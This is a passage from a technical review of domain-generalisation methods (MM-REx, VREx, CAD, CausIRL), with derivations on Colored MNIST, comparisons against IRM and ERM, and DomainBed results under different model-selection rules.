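$$R_{\text{MM-REx}}(f)=\max_{\sum_e\lambda_e=1,\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}\ \sum_{e}\lambda_e R^e(f) = (1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R^e(f)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e}R^e(f).$$

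Here $m$ is the number of training environments, and $\lambda_{\min}$ sets how far the method extrapolates. At $\lambda_{\min}=0$ the method is the same as robust optimisation. As in mm-IRMv1, a negative weight represents an imaginary environment beyond the training environments.

In the colour example, a weight of 1.5 on the second environment and −0.5 on the first gives a flip rate of $1.5\times0.2-0.5\times0.1=0.25$, at which colour and shape are equally accurate. MM-REx therefore prefers shape to colour once $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −0.5. At $\lambda_{\min}=-7$ the imaginary environment has a flip rate of 0.9, the same as the real test environment. Below −8 the flip rate would exceed 1, which is impossible for a real dataset. The objective can still be computed there, but some examples count negatively.

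MM-REx does not protect against blur if the images in both training environments are equally sharp. *Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (2024) similarly concludes that how well VREx extrapolates depends on the diversity of the training environments.

### The variance penalty

The maximum in MM-REx can switch abruptly between environments during training, as in mm-IRMv1. VREx uses a smooth penalty instead:

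$$R_{\text{VREx}}(f)=\sum_{e}R^e(f)+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1(f),\dots,R^m(f)\big).$$

With $\beta=0$ this is ERM on environments of equal size. As $\beta$ grows, equal risks matter more and low risks matter less.

Error rates show how the trade-off works. The colour-only classifier has errors of 0.1 and 0.2, which sum to 0.3 and have a variance of 0.0025. The shape-only classifier has an error of 0.25 in both environments, so the sum is 0.5 and the variance is zero. Shape has the lower total when $0.5<0.3+0.0025\beta$, that is, when $\beta$ exceeds 80. The threshold depends on how much the training environments differ, even when the pooled data are the same:

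| Training flip rates | Sum of colour errors | Variance of colour errors | $\beta$ above which shape beats colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 | none |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0025 | 80 |
| 0 and 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0225 | 8.9 |

Training uses a smooth loss because error rates have no useful gradient. Under logistic loss, the colour-only predictor from the previous section has losses of 0.336 and 0.509, and the threshold for $\beta$ is about 37. Each loss differs from their mean by 0.087, and this predictor's IRMv1 gradient has the same magnitude in each environment. The VREx and IRMv1 penalties are therefore identical for this predictor, apart from a factor of two.

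They differ when a predictor combines colour and shape. For the two-bit predictor $f=s\,x_1+t\,x_2$ from the previous section, where $a$ depends on the label noise and $b$ on the colour flip rate, the squared-error risk (with a factor of one half) is

$$R=\tfrac12(1+s^2+t^2)-sa+t\,b\,(sa-1).$$

Only the last term depends on the flip rate. The risk is the same at two different flip rates only if $t=0$, which means the predictor ignores colour, or if $s=1/a$. A predictor with $s=1/a$ always has a higher loss than the best shape-only predictor. With a very large $\beta$, VREx therefore selects shape at any level of label noise below 50%, including the levels below 14.6% at which IRMv1 can settle on a predictor that uses colour. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, confirmed this for 10% label noise and training flip rates of 0.2 and 0.25. VREx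 had the same loss as the shape-only predictor at every flip rate they tested.

### When equal risk implies invariance

The two-bit result comes from a very simple model. In *Risk Variance Penalization*, Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020) objected that VREx lacked theoretical support and proposed a slightly different penalty with a rule for tuning its weight. Krueger and colleagues later published proofs that variants of REx can recover the causal mechanism behind the label.

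The proof for linear models in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* assumes that the inputs include all the direct causes of the label, that the environments differ through interventions on the inputs, and that the label is equally noisy for every input. It also requires three environments for each input variable, each fixing that variable at a different value, so 20 variables require 60 environments. Three values are needed because, if a predictor gives a variable the wrong weight, the condition for equal risk is a quadratic equation in the fixed value. A quadratic has at most two solutions, so that predictor's risk can't be equal at all three values.

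Non-linear models can come close to equal risk without being invariant. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a predictor that matches the best invariant one on all but a fraction $p$ of the observations. Its error rate can vary between environments only on that fraction, so the variance of the error rate is at most $p^2/4$. For $p=1\%$ the bound is 0.000025, and the penalty would add at most 0.025 to the objective even with $\beta=1000$. The predictor could still be wrong on every image in a test environment drawn entirely from that 1%.

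Memorisation weakens VREx as it does IRMv1, because when the losses are near zero in every environment, their variance is also near zero. In one Colored MNIST run described in *Risk Extrapolation*, long training with plain ERM minimised both penalties, although neither was in the objective. Results were best when the penalty's weight was raised after about 100 epochs, when the network had learned useful features but had not yet begun to memorise images. A large penalty at the start pushed the network towards a constant output.

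### The same classifier or the same loss

IRM requires one classifier to be optimal in every environment, whereas VREx requires the classifier's loss to be equal across environments. These requirements conflict when labels are noisier in some environments than in others, because even the best invariant classifier then has unequal losses.

In the regression problem from the previous section, where $Y=X_1+\text{noise}$, the noise has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. IRM accepts the invariant predictor, which uses only $X_1$, but VREx penalises it because its mean squared errors are 10 and 20. Predicting $Y$ by its noisy copy $X_2$ gives an error of 1 in both environments. Because this error is lower and does not vary, the VREx objective is lower for $X_2$ than for $X_1$ at every value of $\beta$. If the variance of the noise in $X_2$ rose to 100 at test, the error would also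 rise to 100.

The general rule follows from the risk of a predictor $uX_1+vX_2$:

$$(u+v-1)^2\sigma_1^2+(v-1)^2\sigma_Y^2+v^2\sigma_2^2,$$

where $\sigma_1^2$ is the variance of $X_1$, and $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of the noise in $Y$ and $X_2$. To keep the risk equal, the factor in front of any variance that changes has to be zero.

| What changes between environments | Condition for equal risk | Solution with the lowest risk |
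|---|---|---|
| Variance of $X_1$ only | $u+v=1$ | Both variables, weighted as in ERM |
| Noise in $X_2$ only | $v=0$ | $X_1$ only |
| Noise in $Y$ only | $v=1$ | $X_2$ only |

*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) concludes that methods based on equal risk must assume equal label noise across environments. Methods based on invariant functions, such as IRM, need only the average label for given causes to stay the same. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the analysis and reaches the same result for unequal label noise.

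Simulations in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* agree with the algebra. When the noise in the spurious variables changed between environments, the mean squared error of REx's estimated weights stayed below 0.01, about as low as IRM's. When the noise in the target changed instead, the error for the spurious variables reached 19.2 in one variant, compared with 0.10 for IRM. Subtracting the variance of the target from each environment's risk did not solve the problem and raised the errors to around 1 in most of the variants where plain REx had worked.

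### Colored MNIST with covariate shift

The same sensitivity to differences in loss could be an advantage when the environments contain different mixtures of inputs. *Risk Extrapolation* tested this on three variants of Colored MNIST. In each, the relation between colour and label still differs between the training environments, and a quantity $p$ controls a second difference:

- **Class imbalance:** $p$ is the share of images that show the digits 0 to 4.
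- **Digit imbalance:** the digits 0 and 5 are absent, and $p$ is the share of images that show 1, 2, 6 or 7.
- **Colour imbalance:** red and green each come in two versions, and $p$ is the probability that a red or green digit has the first version of its colour.

Smaller values of $p$ make the training environments overlap less, and at $p=0$ they share no values of the shifted feature. Class imbalance also changes how common each label is, so only the other two variants add pure covariate shift.

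The paper plots test accuracy for values of $p$ from 0 to 0.5, averaged over three runs, and reports that VREx did significantly better than IRM in all three variants. Both methods used settings originally chosen for IRM. To check that IRM was not just badly tuned, the experimenters also tried 340 random settings for each value of $p$ and counted how often each method beat the 50% accuracy of random guessing.

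| Variant | $p$ | VREx above chance | IRM above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | 0.1 | 4.4% of settings | none |
| Digit imbalance | 0.1 | 23.7% of settings | none |
| Colour imbalance | 0.2 | 2.0% of settings | none |

VREx can therefore work where IRM fails, but rarely without careful tuning. In the colour variant, about seven of the 340 settings succeeded. VREx's advantage also depends on $p$. When $p$ was above 0.5, IRM often succeeded with more settings than VREx, and VREx more often produced degenerate models with higher accuracy at test than in training.

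The paper's explanation is that VREx spreads a model's limited capacity more evenly over the possible inputs, while ERM and IRM divide it according to how common each input is in training. Its example is a model that must guess between two kinds of input without seeing them. A wrong guess gives a loss of 3 on the first kind and 1 on the second, and the first kind makes up 40% of one training environment and 50% of the other. ERM always guesses the first kind, for an average training loss of 0.55, but its loss rises to 1 if only the second kind occurs at test. Guessing the first kind 75% of the time gives an average loss of 0.75 whatever the mixture, so this is the solution that makes the risk equal across environments. The accuracies are consistent with this explanation, but they do not measure how the trained networks divided their capacity.

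In each of the three variants, label noise is the same for every digit. If some digits have noisier labels than others, changing the mixture of digits also changes the shape classifier's risk. Suppose half the digits have 15% label noise and the other half 35%, and the cleaner half makes up 80% of one environment and 20% of the other. The shape classifier then has errors of 0.19 and 0.31, with a sum of 0.5 and a variance of 0.0036. The colour classifier, with errors of 0.1 and 0.2, has both a lower sum and a lower variance, so no value of $\beta$ gives the shape classifier the lower VREx objective. The best prediction for each digit is still the same in both environments, as IRM requires.

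Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of this kind in *Weighted Risk Invariance*. Their method, WRI, weights each example's loss by how common its invariant features are in the other environment, so that both environments have the same weighted mixture of digits. In the example above, this makes the risks of a predictor based on shape equal again. The invariant features are unknown in practice, so WRI estimates their distribution while it trains the predictor, and this procedure is not guaranteed to converge.

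| Test accuracy | Uneven label noise, same digit mixture | Uneven label noise, different digit mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.8% | 51.1% |
| IRM | 67.2% | 61.3% |
| VREx | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| WRI | 75.1% | 74.7% |

VREx loses 9 points when the digit mixtures differ and IRM loses 6, though the gap is within the reported uncertainty. VREx beats ERM by 7 points, even though its penalty is lower for colour than for shape on a simplified version of the data. Wong and colleagues selected the models using data from the test environment, which the methods would not have in normal use.

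Unequal noise in the images also makes the losses unequal. In the two-bit problem, Jin and colleagues found that when $\beta$ was very large, this noise caused VREx to produce a predictor that always outputs zero.

### Standard datasets

VREx showed no clear advantage over ERM when *Risk Extrapolation* compared them on the DomainBed datasets, with models selected on held-out training data. These datasets include VLCS and PACS, the picture collections from the previous section, and OfficeHome, which contains images of everyday objects in several visual styles.

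| Test accuracy | ERM | IRM | VREx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.9% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 85.8% |
| OfficeHome | 67.5% | 66.6% | 66.7% |

VREx is within one point of ERM on all four. The Colored MNIST scores are averages over runs that each hold out a different environment, so they are not comparable with the 68.7% VREx reached on reversed colours alone, with settings tuned on the test environment. Wong and colleagues also found that the three methods performed similarly on five DomainBed datasets of real images, with average accuracies of 62.0% for ERM, 60.1% for IRM and 61.0% for VREx.

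## CAD and CausIRL: making the features look alike across environments

Unlike IRM and VREx, which compare a model's predictions with the labels in each environment, CAD and CausIRL add a penalty that grows when images from different environments produce different features. The penalty is meant to give the classifier the same kind of input in every environment. However, features can have the same distribution in two environments and still relate to the label differently. Whether the penalty responds to this difference depends on how the method matches features.

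### CAD: when a representation is optimal

CAD stands for contrastive adversarial domain bottleneck, a penalty that limits how much the features reveal about the environment. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, derive it from a two-stage problem. An encoder first turns each input $X$ into features $Z$. Someone then trains a classifier on $Z$ with unlimited data from one source environment $s$, and uses it in a target environment $t$. Several classifiers may fit the source equally well, so the encoder's score depends on the worst of them:

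$$R_{\text{IDG}}=\mathbb{E}_{s,t}\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal{H}^*_s} R^t_h[Y\mid Z]\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{H}^*_s$ is the set of classifiers with the lowest possible risk in the source, and IDG stands for idealised domain generalisation.

The theory assumes that the best prediction for an input is the same in every environment where that input occurs. It also assumes that every environment has the same set of best predictions, which for ordinary classification means that each class appears at least once. Under these assumptions, Ruan and colleagues prove that an encoder is optimal if and only if it meets two conditions:

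- Some classifier on $Z$ achieves the lowest possible risk in all environments at once.
- The support of $Z$, meaning the set of feature values that occur with non-zero probability, is the same in every environment.

If the supports differ, a target image can have feature values that never occur in the source. Two classifiers that agree on the source can disagree on that image, and then at least one of them is wrong. If the first condition fails, cats in the source and dogs in the target might have the same feature values.

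Equal supports are a weaker requirement than the equal distributions that most earlier matching methods aimed for. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) had already argued that requiring equal distributions is too strict when environments partly overlap, and gave examples in which ERM on the source data does better than matching distributions.

Both conditions also cover the target environment, which is unavailable in normal training. Ruan and colleagues prove that information about the target is necessary. Without it, for every target outside the source data on which a learned representation beats constant features, there are many others on which it does worse. They also ran experiments on PACS, the collection of pictures in four styles. Classifiers fitted to one style averaged 96.7% accuracy on the others when the encoder had trained on all four styles,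 but 82.6% when the encoder's training left out the target style.

### The CAD loss step by step

Supports are hard to compare from samples, so CAD penalises the mutual information $I[Z;D]$ between the features $Z$ and the environment $D$, which measures how much knowing $Z$ reduces uncertainty about $D$. It is zero only when the features have the same distribution, and therefore the same support, in every environment.

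An older method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), uses adversarial feature matching like that in the section on IRM, with a second network that guesses the environment. Such training is often unstable, and an imperfect guesser underestimates the information in the features. CAD avoids the second network by using similarities between images in a batch:

1. Take an image $X$ from environment $D$, compute its features $Z=e(X)$, and draw $n$ other images whose environments are known.
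2. Take the inner product of $Z$ with the features of each of these images, exponentiate it, and divide by the total. This gives weights that sum to 1.
3. Add up the weights of the images that come from environments other than $D$.
4. Use the negative logarithm of this sum as the penalty.

If $\mathbf{X}$ is the set of drawn images and $\mathbf{X}_{\neg D}$ contains those from other environments, the loss is

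$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAD}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}-\lambda\log\frac{\sum_{X'\in\mathbf{X}_{\neg D}}\exp\big(e(X')^\top Z\big)}{\sum_{X''\in\mathbf{X}}\exp\big(e(X'')^\top Z\big)}.$$

Suppose a batch has two images from the same environment as $X$ and two from another. If all four inner products are equal, the other environment has half the weight and the penalty is 0.69. If the inner products are 2 for the images from the same environment and 0 for the other two, the other environment's weight falls to 12% and the penalty rises to 2.13.

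The weight on images from the same environment is CAD's estimate of the probability that $Z$ came from $D$. Minimising the logarithm of that probability would follow the derivation more directly, but Ruan and colleagues found this numerically unstable, because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. They instead maximise the logarithm of one minus the probability.

The prediction term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ can be an ordinary classification loss. If the images have no labels, it can instead reward features that identify a matching description of each image, such as its caption.

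The label-conditional version, CondCAD, penalises $I[Z;D\mid Y]$. It follows the same steps but compares each image only with images that have the same label, for example photographs of dogs with sketches of dogs. Ruan and colleagues used this version whenever labels were available, so the scores they report as CAD on labelled benchmarks are for CondCAD. The copy of DomainBed's algorithm list on Ecosyste.ms includes both CAD and CondCAD.

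### CausIRL: from a causal model to split batches

CausIRL derives a similar penalty from a causal argument. In *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022) assume that hidden factors such as shape, position and colour generate each image. In their model, the label $Y$ and the environment $D$ both influence these factors but not each other. Factors that depend on $D$ are style variables, and some of them may also depend on $Y$.

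A representation $Z$ is invariant if the environment $D$ has no total causal effect on it, meaning that intervening to change $D$ would not change the distribution of $Z$. Nothing in the model causes $D$, so setting $D=d$ by intervention gives the same distribution of $Z$ as selecting the data where $D=d$. The causal condition therefore holds exactly when $p(Z\mid D=d)$ is the same for every $d$.

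If it is, any mixture of environments also has the same feature distribution as any other mixture. CausIRL uses this fact to compare all the environments with a single distance:

1. Draw $n$ images from each training environment.
2. For each environment, choose a random cut point between 0 and $n$.
3. Put the images before the cut in one batch and those after it in another.
4. Measure the distance between the two batches' features, multiply it by $\lambda$, and add it to the classification loss.

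The DomainBed-style code in Chevalley and colleagues' appendix agrees with this algorithm. It chooses a new cut for each environment at every step and sets the penalty to zero if either batch has fewer than two images. Ordinary matching measures the distance between every pair of environments, so it needs ten distances for five environments, while CausIRL needs one.

CausIRL can use different distances. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) maps each feature vector to a space of functions and compares the averages there. A kernel $k$, which scores the similarity of two vectors, makes this possible without computing the map. For batches $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and $z'_1,\dots,z'_{n'}$,

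$$\text{MMD}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z_j)+\frac{1}{n'^2}\sum_{i,j}k(z'_i,z'_j)-\frac{2}{nn'}\sum_{i,j}k(z_i,z'_j).$$

This is the sum of the average similarities within each batch, minus twice the average similarity between the two batches. With a Gaussian kernel, $k(z,z')=e^{-\gamma\lVert z-z'\rVert^2}$, and unlimited data, it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The code adds seven such kernels, with $\gamma$ from 0.001 to 1,000, to detect differences at several scales.

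CORAL (correlation alignment) compares only the means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $C$ of the features. Up to scaling, it can take the form

$$\text{CORAL}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\lVert C_1-C_2\rVert_F^2,$$

where the second term adds up the squared differences between matching entries of the two matrices. Two distributions with the same mean and covariance have zero distance even if their shapes differ.

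Chevalley and colleagues describe the mixture penalty as softer than pairwise matching. With two training environments, the squared MMD between the batches is $(w-w')^2$ times the squared MMD between the environments, where $w$ and $w'$ are environment 1's shares of the first and second batches. Averaged over random cuts in large batches, this factor is $\tfrac23(1-\ln 2)$, or about 0.20. CausIRL with MMD therefore applies, on average, the ordinary MMD penalty at about a fifth of the weight in this case, with extra randomness from the cuts.

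Chevalley and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where the label and environment were drawn independently. One factor depended only on the label, one only on the environment, and one on both. At $\lambda=10$, a classifier trained to detect the environment from the features fell to chance accuracy (50%), but accuracy on the label was only 54.2%. They attribute this loss to a strong correlation between label and environment, but the two are independent in their equations. The factor that depends only on the label would allow 69% accuracy with no information about the environment. The penalty therefore removed more information about the label than invariance required.

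### Why marginal matching overlooks colour

Marginal matching compares the distribution of features across environments regardless of label, while conditional matching compares it separately for each label. This difference is decisive in Colored MNIST. The derivation below uses the two-bit version of the problem from the IRM section and does not come from either paper.

With equally common labels and a colour flip rate $p$, the share of red digits is

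$$\tfrac12(1-p)+\tfrac12p=\tfrac12$$

in every environment. A feature that contains only colour therefore has the same distribution everywhere, and marginal matching gives it no penalty. Among digits with label 1, however, the share of red is $1-p$, which is 90% in one training environment and 80% in the other. Conditional matching can penalise this difference.

Marginal matching does penalise features that contain both shape and colour, because the two agree on 70% of images at a flip rate of 0.1 and on 65% at 0.2. The only deterministic features with exactly the same distribution in both environments are shape alone, colour alone and a constant. Colour has the lowest training loss of these, so exact marginal matching selects it and fails on reversed colours just as ERM does. Exact conditional matching leaves only shape and a constant, so minimising the loss selects shape.

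The mutual information between colour and environment shows how strong the conditional penalty is. The objective here is the average logistic loss plus $\lambda$ times the conditional information, and the last column of the table gives the $\lambda$ above which shape has a lower value of this objective than colour.

| Training flip rates | $I[\text{colour};D]$ | $I[\text{colour};D\mid Y]$ | $\lambda$ for conditional matching |
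|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 and 0.15 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.010 | 14 |
| 0 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.117 | 1.2 |

Larger differences among the training environments strengthen conditional matching, just as they strengthen IRMv1 and VREx, but they do not make marginal matching penalise a colour-only feature.

Neither paper's theory rules out this failure. In CausIRL's model, colour is a style variable because the environment affects how it is generated. But half the digits are red in every environment, so the environment has no total effect on colour, and a representation based only on colour meets the definition of invariance. CAD's theorem does not apply because the most likely label for some combinations of shape and colour reverses at test time. *Prominent Roles of Conditionally Invariant Components* (2023) identifies a related failure in domain adaptation, where the learner also has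 unlabelled data from the target. Matching feature distributions can fail there because of "label-flipping features", and including features whose distribution given the label stays the same across domains can correct this.

### Colored MNIST scores

Chevalley and colleagues partly test the derivation. Each figure is the average of three runs that each hold out a different colour environment, as in the DomainBed scores for VREx. The columns differ in the data used to select the models. DANN matches the marginal distributions, and CDANN matches the distributions conditional on the label.

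| Test accuracy | Held-out training data | Held-out training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% |
| CORAL | 51.5% | 39.7% | 58.6% |
| CausIRL with CORAL | 51.7% | 39.1% | 58.4% |
| MMD | 51.5% | 36.8% | 63.3% |
| CausIRL with MMD | 51.6% | 36.9% | 63.7% |
| DANN | 51.5% | 40.7% | 57.0% |
| CDANN | 51.7% | 39.1% | 59.5% |
| IRM | 52.0% | 40.3% | 67.7% |
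| VREx | 51.8% | 36.9% | 67.0% |

In the two-bit problem, ERM and exact marginal matching both use shape when either of the first two environments is the test set, and colour when the reversed environment is the test set. Their average accuracy would be $(75+75+10)/3$, or 53.3%. The accuracies in the first column are close to this. In the second column, marginal matching is not clearly better than ERM. CausIRL is within a percentage point of the ordinary penalty it replaces, as the calculation for two environments suggests.

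The third column agrees less well, because both MMD methods beat ERM by more than 5 points. If neither of the other two runs exceeded the 75% achievable from shape, MMD's accuracy on reversed colours must have been at least 40%. The same calculation gives 23% for ERM. The averages do not show whether MMD learned shape or was over-regularised. A constant feature satisfies any matching penalty and gives 50% accuracy on reversed colours, so selection on test data would favour an over-regularised model over one that uses colour.

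The predicted advantage of conditional matching is also unclear. CDANN scores 2.5 points above DANN when selection uses the test environment, but 1.6 points below it when selection uses a held-out training environment. Both differences are within the combined reported uncertainty. The advantage may be unclear because small batches obscure the colour difference between environments. With 32 images of one class from each environment, the expected difference in the number with the usual colour is 3.2, and its standard deviation is 2.8. CondCAD has no score here because Ruan and colleagues left the MNIST datasets out of their DomainBed experiments.

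### Why pixel noise is different

Pixel noise changes the images themselves, so it can change the feature distribution whatever the labels. Consider a feature that is a weighted sum of pixels, $z=w^\top x$, and add independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel. The variance of the feature rises by $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$. If two training environments have noise levels $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the difference in variance is

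$$(\sigma_2^2-\sigma_1^2)\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

CORAL and MMD respond to this difference. Averaging 25 pixels reduces the difference to a twenty-fifth of its single-pixel value, and the resulting feature can still show whether a stroke passes through that area. Matching therefore favours features that are less sensitive to noise, which should also help when the test images are noisier than the training images. Conditional matching has the same effect because the noise is independent of the label.

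As with the other penalties, this derivation applies only if the training environments differ, here in their noise levels. The encoder can also reduce the CORAL penalty by rescaling its features, as with the early version of the IRM penalty. ERM already discourages noise-sensitive features, because they make its training predictions less accurate. Neither paper includes experiments with pixel noise, and CAD's results on NoisyMNIST come from later work.

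The closest test in Chevalley and colleagues is Rotated MNIST, where each environment shows the digits at a different angle between 0 and 75 degrees. Rotation also changes the images directly, but ERM already reaches about 98% accuracy, which leaves almost no room for improvement. CORAL, MMD and both versions of CausIRL are within 0.2 points of ERM under every selection rule.

### When class proportions differ

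Marginal matching can remove useful features when some classes are more common in one environment than in another. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) proves a lower bound on the combined error in this case. In a simple version of the bound, the features have the same distribution in two environments, so any classifier that uses them predicts label 1 for the same share $r$ of images in both. Its error rate is at least $|r-\pi_1|$ in the first and $|r-\pi_2|$ in the second, where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the true shares of label 1. The two error rates therefore sum to at least $|\pi_1-\pi_2|$.

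In CMNIST+, the dataset from the section on IRM, the label shares are 90% and 10%. Perfect marginal matching would force an average training error of at least 40%, while a classifier that uses only shape has an error of 25%. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that when label proportions differ, better alignment increases the combined error, and methods that align features while minimising source error are fundamentally flawed.

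*Understanding the Limits of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation via Data Poisoning* (2021) points out that adaptation can still fail when the proportions are equal, a case in which the 2019 bound is uninformative. The colour-only feature in Colored MNIST is an example of such a failure.

Ruan and colleagues answer the objection in two ways. First, their optimality condition requires the same feature values to occur in every environment, but not equally often, so a feature that identifies the class perfectly meets it even if the class proportions differ. The basic CAD penalty is stricter, because such a feature still reveals something about the environment when the proportions differ. Their proof deals with this by minimising that information only among features that retain everything needed for prediction, but a loss with a finite $\lambda$ can trade predictive information for a lower penalty.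 The second and more practical answer is CondCAD, which does not penalise a feature that contains only the class, because the feature reveals nothing more about the environment once the label is known.

CausIRL's model rules out this problem by assuming that the environment has no effect on the label. Chevalley and colleagues still expect some conflict between invariance and accuracy, because a factor can depend on both the environment and the label, and they offer the softer penalty as a better compromise. The softer penalty does not remove the lower bound, which applies to any features that match exactly across environments.

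### Scores on other datasets

Both papers also report results on five DomainBed datasets of larger images, including TerraIncognita, which contains camera-trap photographs of animals at different locations, and DomainNet, which covers six visual styles. The individual scores come from models selected using data from the test environment.

| Test accuracy | ERM | CAD | CORAL | CausIRL with CORAL | MMD | CausIRL with MMD |
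|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.6% | 78.0% | 77.7% | 78.2% | 77.9% | 78.1% |
| PACS | 86.7% | 87.3% | 87.1% | 87.6% | 87.2% | 86.6% |
| OfficeHome | 66.4% | 67.0% | 68.4% | 67.7% | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| TerraIncognita | 53.0% | 53.5% | 52.8% | 53.4% | 52.0% | 52.2% |
| DomainNet | 41.3% | 41.5% | 41.8% | 42.1% | 23.5% | 40.6% |
| Average | 65.0% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 65.8% | 61.4% | 64.5% |
| Average, selected on training data | 63.3% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 64.2% | 58.8% | 62.8% |

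CAD's average is half a point above ERM's under both selection rules. Ruan and colleagues set $\lambda=0.00001$ for these runs, which makes the objective almost identical to ERM, so a close result is unsurprising. CausIRL's largest improvement is on DomainNet, where it raises MMD's accuracy by 17 points, to just below ERM's. With CORAL, CausIRL averages 0.2 points above the ordinary CORAL penalty under one selection rule and 0.4 points below it under the other.

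Ruan and colleagues' much higher scores come mainly from CLIP, a model already trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. They froze a small version of CLIP and trained an extra layer on top. Adding CAD raised the average score on the five datasets from 65.3% to 66.2% when they selected models using the test environment, but only from 63.4% to 63.5% when they selected models using training data.

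On two scientific datasets, Chevalley and colleagues found that ERM scored higher than every matching method. Camelyon17 tests whether a model can detect tumours in tissue from a new hospital. ERM reached 70.3%, compared with 62.7% for CausIRL with CORAL and 63.4% for CausIRL with MMD, although results varied widely between runs. On RxRx1, which contains cell images from different experimental batches, ERM reached 29.9% and the two versions of CausIRL reached 29.0% and 28.9%.

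## Colour reversed at test: reported gains and the effect of model selection

When the test environment reverses the colours of Colored MNIST, a classifier that uses shape can beat one that uses colour by 65 points. The first published experiments with IRM came close to this margin. A large comparison a year later found almost no difference between IRM and ERM on the same benchmark under two of its three rules for model selection. The results differed mainly because of the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate and the penalty weight $\lambda$.

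### The original scores

Arjovsky and colleagues trained multilayer perceptrons (networks of fully connected layers) at colour flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and tested them at 0.9. For reference, they also trained a network with ERM on grey images, so that it could not use colour. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* later reused IRM's hyperparameters, replacing only the penalty, and also tested robust optimisation.

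| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Estimated share of images decided by colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% | 94% |
| Robust optimisation | 88.9% | 22.3% | 89% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% | 5% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% | 8% |
| VREx | 71.5% | 68.7% | 4% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% | 1% |
| Shape read perfectly | 75% | 75% | 0% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the two accuracies, and neither paper reports it. Suppose a model follows colour on a share $c$ of the images and shape on the rest. Colour gives the correct label on 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images, while shape is equally reliable in both, so the gap between training and test accuracy is $0.75c$. For grey images the true share is zero, so the calculated 1%, which comes from ordinary overfitting, gives an idea of the error in this estimate.

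IRM closed most of the gap between ERM and the greyscale network, but its accuracy was still 6 points below the greyscale network's. By the same estimate, about half of this difference arose because IRM still used colour, and the other half because it recognised shape less accurately (about 70%, compared with 73% for the greyscale network). ERM's training accuracy was 87.4%, above the 85% that the best possible classifier would reach, so its network must also have memorised some individual images.

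Arjovsky and colleagues checked invariance directly by plotting how often the label was 1 at each value of the network's output. With IRM, the curves for the three environments lay closer together than with ERM but still separated at extreme outputs. The researchers suggest this is because few images produce such outputs, which makes small differences between environments hard to estimate.

VREx scored 1.8 points above IRM. This gap is smaller than the 2.5-point standard deviation of IRM's score over ten runs, so the experiment does not show which method is better. Robust optimisation scored close to ERM, as expected from the error rates in the section on VREx.

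These scores depend on the hyperparameters, but Arjovsky and colleagues do not state which data they used to choose them or how large the networks were. The table in *Risk Extrapolation* marks some of its results as tuned on the test set. VREx and MM-REx used IRM's settings, so they would share any advantage IRM gained from tuning on test data.

### DomainBed and its three selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the test-bed DomainBed to compare nine methods under identical conditions (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020). They argue that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, and that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing them. Many earlier papers gave no such rule, so readers could not tell whether a gain came from the method or from the tuning.

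They applied three selection rules:

1. Hold out part of the data from every training environment, pool these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them.
2. Hold out one whole training environment at a time, train on the others, and average the accuracies on the held-out environments. Choose the hyperparameters with the highest average and retrain on all the training environments.
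3. Choose the model with the highest accuracy on held-out data from the test environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this the oracle rule.

The first rule assumes that the test data resemble the training data. The second assumes that the training and test environments are random draws from the same population of environments.

For each method and test environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz drew 20 random hyperparameter settings and used each selection rule to choose among them. They trained on 80% of the data from each environment and kept 20% for selection. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so that the reported uncertainty would include chance variation in the search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks. On Colored MNIST they used a small convolutional network and no data augmentation.

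The following table shows accuracy on the reversed colours alone, after training at flip rates of 0.1 and 0.2. It includes ERM, IRM and the feature-matching methods from the previous section.

| Test accuracy at a flip rate of 0.9 | Held-out training data | Held-out training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| IRM | 10.1% | 10.0% | 65.2% |
| CORAL | 10.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
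| MMD | 10.5% | 22.8% | 50.2% |
| DANN | 10.0% | 10.2% | 29.3% |
| CDANN | 10.4% | 11.8% | 40.5% |

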